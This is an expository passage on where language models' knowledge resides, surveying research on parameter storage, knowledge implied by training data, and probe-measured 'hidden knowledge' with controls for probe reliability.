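Real embedding models do far worse than the geometry allows. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short documents, each describing what a person likes. Each of its 1,000 queries is a question about who likes a certain thing, and two documents are relevant to it. Leading embedding models, with 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions, struggled to get even 20% of the relevant documents into their first 100 results. They also failed on a version with only 46 documents, which freely optimised vectors can solve in 12 dimensions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a chatbot model, read the 46 documents instead of comparing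 one vector for each, and answered all 1,000 queries correctly.

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared the best possible query vectors with those that trained models produce, using 20 datasets. They kept the document vectors fixed and used the correct answers to search for the best vector for each query. On nearly all the datasets, these vectors retrieved at least 95% of the relevant documents on average, even with the 768 dimensions of DistilBERT, a small and fairly old model. The vectors that trained models produced from the query's text rarely retrieved more than 50%, and often less than 25%.

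Further training on example queries helped mainly on those queries. On BRIGHT, a set of questions that take some reasoning to match with the right documents, Qwen3-Embedding-4B retrieved 98% of the relevant documents for the queries it had trained on but only 25% for new ones. Wikum and colleagues also construct an artificial search task. A small network can produce query vectors that solve it perfectly, but a broad class of training methods would need exponentially many steps to do better than chance.

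## Where a model's knowledge comes from and whether it can go beyond its texts

A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the only numbers it retains from training. It computes hidden states anew for every text, so they cannot hold that knowledge between texts. If a chatbot names the continent that Kenya is in, and the question did not mention the continent, the answer must come from the parameters.

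### How a layer adds a fact

The toy model from the first section shows how parameters can hold a small piece of knowledge. At the position of "cat" in "the cat", the hidden state after the attention part was (1, 2, −0.5), and the feed-forward part then added (−1.5, −1, 1.5). Suppose one neuron makes this addition, with input weights (1, 0, 0) and output vector (−1.5, −1, 1.5). The program takes the dot product of the hidden state and the input weights, replaces a negative result with zero, multiplies the output vector by the result, and adds the product to the hidden state.

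| Text | Hidden state at "cat" | Dot product with (1, 0, 0) | Amount added |
|---|---|---|---|
| the cat | (1, 2, −0.5) | 1 | (−1.5, −1, 1.5) |
| sat cat | (−0.5, 2.5, 0) | −0.5, replaced by 0 | nothing |

Before the addition, "cat" had the highest logit (4.5) and "sat" had a logit of 0. Afterward, "sat" has the highest logit (3.5). The toy model's knowledge that "sat" can follow "the cat" is therefore stored in six parameters, which affect the output only when the hidden state is suitable. GPT-3 has 4.7 million such neurons in its 96 layers. Their input weights and output vectors make up about 116 billion of its 175 billion parameters.

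Geva and colleagues proposed this reading of the feed-forward part in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021). They found neurons that responded to recognisable patterns, such as passages about television shows, and whose output vectors made certain next tokens more likely. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues tried to locate individual facts. They gave GPT-2 XL a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that the model no longer favoured "Seattle". They then restored the original hidden states one at a time and found that those at the subject's last token, in the middle layers, did the most to recover the answer. They could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by changing a single feed-forward matrix in those layers.

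The word "locating" slightly overstates what this tracing method does. Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that edits can also succeed in layers other than the ones the method picks out, so a fact probably isn't stored in a single place.

In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) traced how a model forms its answer. They asked Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model with 36 layers, questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?" For each of three continents (Africa, Asia and Europe), they averaged the hidden states at the end of the question for two countries. Then, for 96 questions about other countries, they checked whether the hidden state was closer to the average for the correct continent than to the average for one wrong continent. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

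| After layer | Hidden states closer to the correct continent |
|---|---|
| 21 | 69.8% |
| 24 | 75.0% |
| 26 | 82.3% |
| 28 | 96.9% |
| 33 | 100% |

The hidden states for the two countries in a pair differed detectably from the first layer, as expected, because the question names the country. Information about the continent emerged gradually. The hidden state has the same number of coordinates at every layer, so the change between layers 21 and 33 was in what the layers had written into it.

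When Wei and colleagues replaced the hidden state after layer 32 with the one from a question about a country on another continent, the model's answer changed to that other continent on all 96 questions. Reversing only the direction they had fitted to the requested country changed the answer on 15 questions, and removing the component along that direction changed none, so the direction captures only part of how the model finds the fact. The timing also differed somewhat between Llama and Gemma models.

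### How many bits a parameter holds

To measure how much information a model's parameters can store, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, trained transformers on biographies of invented people. They drew each birthplace, university and employer at random, which made the information easy to count. For instance, a birthplace picked with equal probability from 200 cities contains log₂ 200, or about 7.6, bits. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared around 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Wide and narrow models of the same total size stored about the same amount.

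Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* They trained GPT-style models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The 3.6-bit figure measures raw storage, while the 2-bit figure covers facts that a model can use to answer questions.

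At these rates, GPT-3's parameters could hold between 44 and 79 gigabytes. A hidden state holds about 25 kilobytes, so the parameters have room for roughly two to three million times as much.

GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, which leaves it only about 2 bits of storage per token even at the higher rate. An uncompressed token from its vocabulary takes almost 16 bits. A model with so little storage can keep only a fraction of its training text word for word, and it reduces its error most by learning regularities that help it predict many texts. Morris and colleagues found that their models memorised ordinary text until they were full, then memorised less of each text as they began to generalise.

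### Tracing answers to the training texts

For most chatbots, nobody outside the company can check whether a fact was in the training data. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the OLMo 2 models, whose developers publish the whole training corpus. The study's multiple-choice questions, on which guessing would score 25%, covered material in the corpus and events after March 2025, when the models were already out.

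| Model size | Seen, academic texts | Seen, web texts | Unseen, news quiz | Unseen, current events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 75.5% | 70.1% | 33.9% | 32.9% |
| 13 billion | 79.8% | 74.3% | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| 32 billion | 83.0% | 80.2% | 43.6% | 43.8% |

The gap is somewhat exaggerated because Ye and colleagues discarded every question that any of the three models had answered correctly in 11 open-ended attempts, which left the hardest ones. They did this to make sure that the models didn't know the unseen facts. A gap remained without this filter, though its size varied.

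The largest model still beat guessing by almost 20 points on events that happened after its training ended. A possible explanation is that the question and the four options give the model new information, and a model that has learned how elections or football seasons usually go can rule out some of the options.

A model can retain something from a single mention in the corpus. The smallest model correctly answered 53.6% of questions about entities that occurred exactly once and 86.5% of those about the most common entities. For the largest model, the figures were 68.2% and 92.2%. The count relies on exact spelling, so some entities counted once may also appear under other names. Ye and colleagues also find signs that the models encode some rare facts without giving them as answers.

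### Stated, implied and undetermined

"Beyond the training texts" can mean two quite different things, so it helps to sort knowledge by its relation to those texts:

- **Stated:** at least one text contains the fact, like a country's continent.
- **Implied:** no text contains the fact, but several texts together determine it or make it likely.
- **Undetermined:** the texts leave the question open.

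Suppose someone tosses two coins and hides how the first one landed. One diary entry reads "The first coin landed the same way up as the second", and another, in a different book, reads "The second coin landed heads". Neither entry alone gives any information about how the first coin landed, but together they show that it landed heads. A model that learns from both books could state this even though neither author wrote it down. If the training data contains neither book and no other evidence about the first toss, the result can't be determined from it.

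A theorem from information theory, the data-processing inequality, rules out learning undetermined facts in training. Let X be a fact about the world, D the training data and M the trained parameters. Training computes M from D, with the help of random numbers that have nothing to do with X. Then

I(X; M) ≤ I(X; D)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another on average. For the hidden coin, I(X; D) is 0 without the books, so I(X; M) is also 0. If the only evidence is a witness who reports coin tosses correctly 90% of the time, I(X; D) is 0.53 bits, and no model trained on the report can have more than that.

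The inequality holds for every width. A wider model starts with more random numbers, but these contain no information about the coin. The developers also know things about the world and might pass some of them on through the model's design, so strictly speaking D should include everything they put in, such as design choices and human ratings of answers. But the width itself can add very little information, because it is a single number and 12,288 takes only 14 bits to write down.

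A model can still guess correctly about a fact that its training texts don't settle, just as anyone can guess a coin toss, but its parameters contain nothing that distinguishes a right guess from a wrong one.

### What the inequality leaves open

Deduction is the most important way to get new results within this limit. The inequality concerns what the data determine, however much work it takes to derive it. For example, the rules of arithmetic determine the product of any two 50-digit numbers, including pairs that nobody has multiplied. A model that has learned the rules can produce an answer that appears in no text without going beyond the information in its data.

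Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It* reports that in March 2023 the philosopher Raphaël Millière gave GPT a program that calculates the 83rd number in the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. GPT worked through the program and got the right result. When he asked for the number directly, GPT answered incorrectly, so it probably hadn't memorised it.

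Ye and colleagues' maths results also differ greatly from their factual ones. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained with reinforcement learning solved 90.1% of school maths problems from its training data on the first attempt, and 87.6% of similar problems that were not in it. It solved 83.4% of variants with changed names and numbers. The model could use the method on problems it had never seen, but there is no such method for working out a news event.

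Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing where it came from. If a model writes the proof in Lean, a language for formal mathematics, a computer can check every step.

Search works in a similar way. A program generates many candidates and keeps those that pass a test, so it can find a proof or a chess move that its first guess would have missed. Tools and new input go further because they supply information that was not in D. If a chatbot looks up today's weather, reads a measurement from a laboratory instrument, or receives new information in a user's prompt, the inequality for its training data no longer limits the answer. This information comes from outside while the system is running and was not already in the vectors.

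The interesting question is therefore how much implied knowledge a model can pick up in training. The best-known demonstrations of this come from materials science, geography and chess.

### Thermoelectric materials in old abstracts

In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (2019), Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues trained word2vec on scientific abstracts. They collected about 3.3 million, published between 1922 and 2018, and kept the 1.5 million that a classifier labeled as relevant to inorganic materials. The program treated each chemical formula as an ordinary word, and its only information about chemistry came from the abstracts. Each word's vector had 200 coordinates.

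The researchers then scaled the vectors to length 1 and ranked materials by the dot product of each material's vector with the vector for "thermoelectric". Thermoelectric materials convert temperature differences into electricity. Of the ranked compounds, 7,663 had never appeared in an abstract alongside a word that would identify them as thermoelectric. Tshitoyan and colleagues treated the highest-ranked of these as predictions and checked the method in three ways.

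The researchers first compared the ranking with physics calculations of the power factor, one component of thermoelectric performance. The top ten predictions averaged 40.8 units, compared with 11.5 for all the untested candidates and 17.0 for known thermoelectrics. The calculations were not used to train the vectors.

Across 83 materials with laboratory measurements, the text-based ranking had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the measured power factors, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The correlation for the physics calculations was 0.31. The text-based result is impressive for a program that only counts words, but the abstracts may already have discussed many of these materials as thermoelectrics, so the comparison tests the ranking more than the ability to predict new thermoelectrics.

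For the third check, the researchers trained separate vectors on the abstracts available before each year from 2001 to 2018 and listed the top 50 untested materials each time. On average, a listed material was eight times as likely as a random untested one to be studied as a thermoelectric within five years. It was three times as likely when the comparison was limited to materials with a calculated band gap, a property that most thermoelectrics need. The top five from the abstracts before 2009 included CuGaTe₂, which other researchers reported in 2012 and which is now among the best thermoelectrics.

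This last check counts a material as a success if anyone studies it, even if it performs badly, so the vectors could score well by predicting which materials will become popular with researchers. Given the calculated power factors, this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Anubhav Jain, one of the researchers, described the method in Berkeley Lab's announcement as a way to find things people should study but haven't.

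The prediction that CsAgGa₂Se₄ would be a good thermoelectric is easy to trace. The compound's name tends to occur near words such as "chalcogenide", "band gap" and "photovoltaic applications". Many good thermoelectrics are chalcogenides, nearly all have a band gap, and thermoelectrics overlap heavily with photovoltaic materials. All these associations had been published, but they were spread across more abstracts than any chemist could read.

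Having fewer dimensions can actually help with this. Word2vec compresses a table of word counts, as an earlier section explained, and short vectors cannot reproduce every cell. Take an invented table of association scores in which a compound has a zero because nobody has tested it:

| | band gap | chalcogenide | thermoelectric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known thermoelectric | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Untested compound | 1 | 2 | 0 |

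With two coordinates per word, the vectors can match this table exactly, including the zero. With one coordinate per word, they have to compromise, and the closest fit by squared error is:

| | band gap | chalcogenide | thermoelectric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known thermoelectric | 2.05 | 4.10 | 1.69 |
| Untested compound | 0.88 | 1.76 | 0.73 |

The zero has turned into 0.73 because the untested compound resembles the known one in its other associations. This 0.73 is the prediction, and it exists only because the vectors were too short to record that nobody had tested the compound. Much shorter vectors would no longer distinguish between words. Word2vec also weights its errors differently from this example. Tshitoyan and colleagues chose 200 coordinates and their other settings by testing how well the vectors solved about 30,000 analogies. GPT-3's hidden states have about 60 times as many coordinates.

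Vectors trained on all of Wikipedia did substantially worse on materials science analogies than vectors trained on the abstracts, even though Wikipedia had about ten times as much text. Leaving out irrelevant abstracts improved the results.

*What Large Language Models Know* (2024), an essay in the journal Critical AI, objects to calling any of this knowledge. It argues that language models learn only how words are distributed relative to other words, with no connection to the things the words refer to, so even their true sentences are true by accident. The essay has a point about justification, since word2vec cannot test a compound. But the thermoelectric results are hard to explain as accidents. The distribution of words in the abstracts depends on what chemists found in their laboratories, so it can agree with measurements that word2vec never received.

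### A city known only by its distances

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a language model can state a fact that its training examples only imply. They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337". Then they trained GPT-3.5 further on 25,225 short examples, nearly all of which gave a distance or compass direction between a coded city and a known one. For example, City 50337 is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney and 11,800 from Santiago, and it lies north of Kinshasa.

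The distance to Sydney places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. The circle around Santiago crosses it at two points, and further distances show which one is the city. The examples made this harder because all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away and the researchers shifted each distance at random by up to 200 kilometres before rounding it.

After this training, they asked the model which city the code stood for, without showing it the distances or letting it write out any reasoning. Across ten training runs with different code names, the model gave the right name 56% of the time on average. It could also combine the result with what it had learned earlier. When given five dishes, one from the city's own country and four from neighbouring countries, it assigned an average probability of 57% to the correct dish, compared with 20% for guessing.

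Popular cities are likely guesses anyway, so Treutlein and colleagues also measured how often the model gave each city's name when the question was about a different code. The model gave the correct city clearly more often than this baseline. The researchers also put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model without the extra training, and it did no better than its baseline. The model with the extra training therefore seems to have worked out the cities during training, instead of recalling the distances and working out the city when asked.

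In another task, each training example contained a single toss of a biased coin. It takes at least 122 tosses to tell a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance with 90% reliability. When asked to choose between the two, every model preferred 80%, but models trained on the 80% coin preferred it more strongly. The researchers could use this difference to correctly identify the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models. The models had learned some information that existed only in the examples taken together, even though many of their answers were wrong.

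The method could also fail, as it did when the hidden city was Ankara. GPT-3.5 tended to name Istanbul instead, even with distances to nearby Turkish cities. Istanbul occurs far more often in ordinary text, and the distances did not outweigh that. The researchers therefore chose famous cities for the main experiment.

When estimating new distances, GPT-4 had an error of about 180 kilometres, compared with 280 for GPT-3.5. This difference can't be attributed to width, because OpenAI does not disclose the architecture of either model, and the two may differ in many other respects. Within each set of runs, the model had no information about "City 50337" before the extra training, and its width was the same before and after.

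### Chess concepts that grandmasters had not used

AlphaZero is probably the best example of a machine with knowledge that humans lacked. This Google DeepMind chess program learned by playing against itself, without any human games, and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract some of that knowledge and teach it to people.

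They looked for concepts as directions in AlphaZero's internal vectors. In a given position, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations, prefers one and rejects others. The researchers computed a vector v for which

v · (state on the preferred line) ≥ v · (state on a rejected line)

held at each step, while keeping v as simple as possible. Such a vector represents something that distinguishes the plan AlphaZero chose from one it turned down. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the published version of the study, compares the search for meaningful concepts among all the possible vectors to looking for a needle in a haystack.

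Most candidate concepts were not useful, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. They tested whether a concept was teachable by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checking whether that version chose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions. They tested whether a concept was new by comparing how well directions from AlphaZero's own games and directions from human games could reproduce its vector, and kept the concepts whose vectors the AlphaZero directions reproduced better.

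Four top grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied examples with AlphaZero's moves, and tried a new set of puzzles. All four improved, but the sample is tiny, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style rather than learning a particular concept. The significance statement, reproduced in New Savanna's *Humans learn new chess concepts from AlphaZero* (2025), calls the result "machine-unique knowledge".

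The data-processing inequality does not rule this out. The rules of chess determine whether a player can force a win from any position, but no human or computer can work out the answer for every position. AlphaZero got closer than people had by playing and searching on an enormous scale. It did not learn from texts, so its success is little evidence of what a language model can learn from reading. It does show that a trained network can contain useful concepts that experts have not yet described.

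The network's width cannot explain which concepts were new, because Schut and colleagues ran both human games and AlphaZero's games through the same network. Its internal state at layer 19 consists of 16,384 numbers. The states from human games spanned 7,857 independent directions and those from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269, so each set left about half of the dimensions unused. The additional 412 directions came from the different positions that arise when AlphaZero plays itself. The grandmasters could study the concepts as moves on a chessboard, so they didn't need the vectors.

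## What researchers measure as hidden knowledge

Hidden knowledge, as researchers measure it, is a correct answer that a model's hidden states favour but its output does not. The facts involved are ordinary, such as which company made a certain bus.

### Ranking the answers to a question

A single answer is a crude test of what a model has learned, because another wording or another random draw can give a different result. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore scored a long list of candidate answers to each question. They paired every correct candidate with every incorrect one and counted how often the correct one scored higher:

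K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

A perfect ranking has a K of 1, and random scores have a K of about 0.5. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, while internal scores can also use its hidden states. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score has a clearly higher average K than every external score.

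Gekhman and colleagues tried three external scores. The first is the probability that the model generates the answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The second adjusts that product for the answer's length. For the third, they gave the model the question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and used the probability of an affirmative response. Their internal score came from a linear probe on the model's hidden state after the question and answer.

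One of the questions for Gemma 2 9B was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called B58.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability | Adjusted for length | Model asked if correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
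| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. By plain probability, "Volvo" ranks above three of the incorrect answers and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so K is 3/8. When the model judges proposed answers, "Volvo Buses" does much better, but it ties with "BMW Group", and a tie doesn't count. Only the probe ranks both correct answers above all the incorrect ones.

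All the probe's scores are below 0.5, so a classifier that accepted only answers scoring above 0.5 would reject even the correct ones. This does not affect K, which depends only on the order of the scores.

### Correct answers that 1,000 attempts missed

The full study covered Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with about 1,700 test questions for each. The questions asked who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. Gekhman and colleagues chose these kinds of question because the answers are hard to guess. For each question, they drew 1,000 answers from the model at random, weighted by its probabilities. For 64% of the questions, these didn't include the correct answer from Wikidata, a public database, so they added it. Another language model judged which answers were correct, and it agreed with human judges more than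 99% of the time.

In all 12 combinations of model and relation, the probe had a higher average K than the best external score. The average gap was 40%, but it was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These figures are relative, so a K of 0.7 for the probe and 0.5 for the best external score would be a gap of 40%. A 40% gap doesn't mean that 40% of what a model has learned is hidden.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the Wikidata answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model never produced it. Under stricter conditions, which also excluded questions with any other correct answer among the samples, the figure was 7.2%.

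When the models always choose the most probable next token, they answer 21.2% of the questions correctly. Picking the sampled answer with the highest probe score raises this to 23.7%, or to 32.0% if the researchers add the correct answer to the samples when it is missing. The last method can't be used on real questions because it requires knowing the answer in advance.

"Never in 1,000 attempts" applies to tests in which the models had to reply with only a name. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied models that can write out their reasoning before they answer, and compared results with this ability on and off. With reasoning on, at least one of up to 100 attempts was correct more often, in some cases nearly twice as often, even on simple factual questions with nothing to work out. Part of the benefit came from extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced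 the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Most of the rest came from recalling related facts, which made the correct answer more likely to follow.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in larger models using only their outputs. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, they took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it after reading the text that leads up to it in the article. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they still failed to answer questions reliably on 25% to 33% of them. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at that club. With reasoning, models recalled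 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

The Wikipedia text may give away some answers, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess. They suggest that the right prompt may bring out knowledge that seems to be accessible only through hidden states. This matters because hidden knowledge, by definition, requires a probe to beat every possible external score. Gekhman and colleagues could test only three, and a better prompt might close some of the gap.

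### A model that answers YES to everything

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) describe a gap with a much simpler cause. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, lists of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed from them. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single edit, such as an added "not". The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

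A linear probe on the model's hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964 when tested on logical structures that were not in the probe's training data. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, so it resembles K but compares answers across different questions.

They then looked at the model's own output logits. The model answers YES if the logit for YES is higher than the logit for NO, which means that the difference between them, the margin, is above zero. Invented margins for four conclusions show how a model can rank the conclusions correctly and still give the same answer every time:

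| Conclusion | Margin | Answer with the cut-off at 0 | Answer with the cut-off at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 5 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 4 | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 2 | YES | NO |
| Invalid | 1 | YES | NO |

This is largely what happened in Qwen3-0.6B. Its margins had an AUC of 0.887 without any probe, but all were above zero. Moving the cut-off to about 2.93 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Villuri and colleagues chose the cut-off on 29 of the 30 logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure.

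Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. The average margin fell from 4.6 standard deviations above zero to almost exactly zero, the order of the conclusions stayed much the same, and accuracy rose to about 81%. The examples seem mainly to have corrected the model's bias towards YES rather than teaching it any logic.

A new cut-off can't fix every failure. When the researchers asked for the letters A and B instead of YES and NO, some larger models' margins were almost perfectly reversed. Qwen3-8B was less accurate than the 4B version when it could answer freely (84.8% against 93.2%), because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO.

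### What a cut-off can explain

Villuri and colleagues claim that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. Their experiments support this for yes-or-no questions about logic in models of up to 8 billion parameters. The claim has weaker support for Gekhman and colleagues' results, because K doesn't use a cut-off. Subtracting 3 from every margin in the table changes two of the answers but not the order of the margins. Likewise, adding any fixed amount to all six Volvo candidates' scores would leave K unchanged.

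An offset that differs between candidates can change K. A model might give "Volvo Buses" a low probability partly because people more often write just "Volvo", and correcting for such preferences could move that answer up the list. The external scores that Gekhman and colleagues used partly correct for them. Asking the model to judge a proposed answer gave the best external score in every setting, and it is the main reason for Llama's small gap. The outputs can therefore contain much more information than the answer a user sees, as Villuri and colleagues argue, but Gekhman and colleagues still found a gap after using this information.

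The two studies also test different abilities. In the logic task, everything the model needs is in the prompt, while a question about an obscure bus requires the model to retrieve a fact from its parameters.

Multiple-choice tests fall in between, since the model needs the fact but can pick it from a list. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2026) compared models' choices with those of probes trained on the correct answers. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the probes were.

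| Test | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, social sciences | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +21.3 | +19.6 |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | +9.3 | +29.3 |

Most tests of factual knowledge showed practically no gap. The large gaps were on questions designed to elicit a particular wrong answer. In BBQ, "undetermined" is the correct choice about half the time, but Llama chose it in only 13% to 27% of cases. A probe trained on BBQ questions can learn how often that option is correct, so part of this gap may come from a bias similar to the one towards YES.

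Villuri and colleagues raise a more general objection to using probes on answers that a model has written itself. When models wrote conclusions instead of checking them, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. With carefully checked labels, the visible features had an AUC of 0.947 for the 4B model, compared with 0.818 for the probe. This was because the models' wrong answers were often fragments, which anyone could recognise without looking at a hidden state.

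Fragments are less of a problem in Gekhman and colleagues' study because the candidates are short names. Their measure, K, compares answers to the same question, so a probe gains nothing from merely distinguishing easy questions from hard ones, even though that can predict quite well whether a model will be right.

### Why more dimensions make a probe easier to fit

A wide hidden state can make a probe look much better than it is. With two coordinates, a straight line can separate three points into any two groups, unless all three lie on one line. With four points this can fail. If they are the corners of a square, no straight line separates one diagonal pair from the other.

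The same reasoning applies to 4,096 coordinates. Suppose that the label y is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. To fit n training examples exactly, the probe needs weights w and a constant b for which

w · hᵢ + b = yᵢ

holds for every hidden state hᵢ from 1 to n. There are 4,097 numbers to choose (4,096 weights and the constant), so 4,097 such equations have a solution whatever the labels are. The only condition is that the hidden states are in general position, which here means that none of them lies in the flat space running through the others.

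Gekhman and colleagues trained each probe on 4,000 answers, a correct and an incorrect one for each of 2,000 questions. For Llama and Mistral, which have 4,096 coordinates, a linear classifier could in principle fit all 4,000 even if the labels were random. Gemma has 3,584 coordinates, so a fit is guaranteed only up to 3,585 points, but a standard counting argument shows that nearly all possible labellings of 4,000 points would still be linearly separable.

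The evidence of knowledge therefore comes from the roughly 1,700 test questions, since even perfect accuracy on the training answers could be memorisation. A probe that had only memorised coin tosses would have an average K of about 0.5 on the test questions. Gekhman and colleagues removed any training question that also appeared in the test. For questions about marriages, they also made sure that nobody who was the subject of a training question was the answer to a test question, or vice versa.

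Another precaution is to compress the hidden states before training a probe on them. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, reduced them to at most 128 numbers and trained a probe on about 1,200 attempts at maths problems. After only four tokens of reasoning, the probe predicted with an AUC of 0.84 whether the final answer would be correct. Its AUC fell to 0.77 on the easy problems alone and 0.72 on the hard ones alone, so part of its success came from recognising which problems were hard.

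### Controls for probes

New test questions do not help if the same shortcut works on them too. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe on a task that has nothing to do with the property of interest. For example, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on this task in new sentences only by memorising words. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure as

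selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe identified parts of speech with 97% accuracy and random labels with 90% accuracy, most of its success could be due to memorisation. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than more complex probes with similar accuracy on parts of speech, meaning that the linear probes were less accurate on random labels.

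A control task has to test for the specific shortcut that concerns researchers. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will lead to a correct answer when inserted elsewhere. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

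A classifier may also do well using the text alone. In the Volvo example, a rule that prefers any answer sharing a word with the question gets all eight pairs right. Gekhman and colleagues did not report a text-only baseline. Every correct answer in their training data matched Wikidata's wording exactly, so the probe may have partly learned what a Wikidata name looks like. That would help it pick out a Wikidata answer that the researchers had added to the list. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because many of the wrong candidates were well-formed names too, but a text-only baseline would show how much it explains.

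Villuri and colleagues did run such checks. Counting the words that a conclusion shared with the premises gave an AUC of 0.759. A more revealing test removed the premises, so that it was impossible to tell whether a conclusion followed from them. The probe's AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.817, but it stayed far above chance because some of the edited sentences were implausible by themselves. When the edit only swapped the roles of people or things in the sentence, removing the premises lowered the AUC from 0.915 to 0.592, so in these cases the probe relied mostly on the logic.

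Sometimes a probe's accuracy clearly exceeds what surface features of the text can explain. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether a request requires outside information, further processing, or an action such as making a booking, then tested the probes on 220 requests with misleading wording. One asked how many cables a report called "Current Stock" lists, which sounds like a request to check an inventory, but the request itself gave the number. The probes beat the best text-based classifier by 20 to 24 percentage points. On ordinary requests, they also beat the models' own classifications by a wide margin. That comparison was uneven, however, because the probes had learned the categories from 1,600 labelled examples and the models had seen four.

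The most demanding control uses another model's hidden states. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Probes trained on a different model's hidden states generally did about as well as probes trained on the model's own. The models were mostly right and wrong on the same questions, and agreed about 80% of the time on factual ones. Much of what the probes detected was therefore the question's difficulty. On questions where the models differed, a model's own hidden states gave an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. This suggests that hidden states contain some information about whether that particular model can recall a fact, but much less than the probes' overall accuracy implies.

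### Searching for truth without labels

The probes in Gekhman and colleagues' study needed correct answers to learn from, which came from Wikidata. Anyone could look up these facts, so they were hidden only in the sense that the model didn't state them. A method that picked out true statements without any labeled examples would be more relevant to the popular claim, because researchers could try it on questions that nobody has answered.

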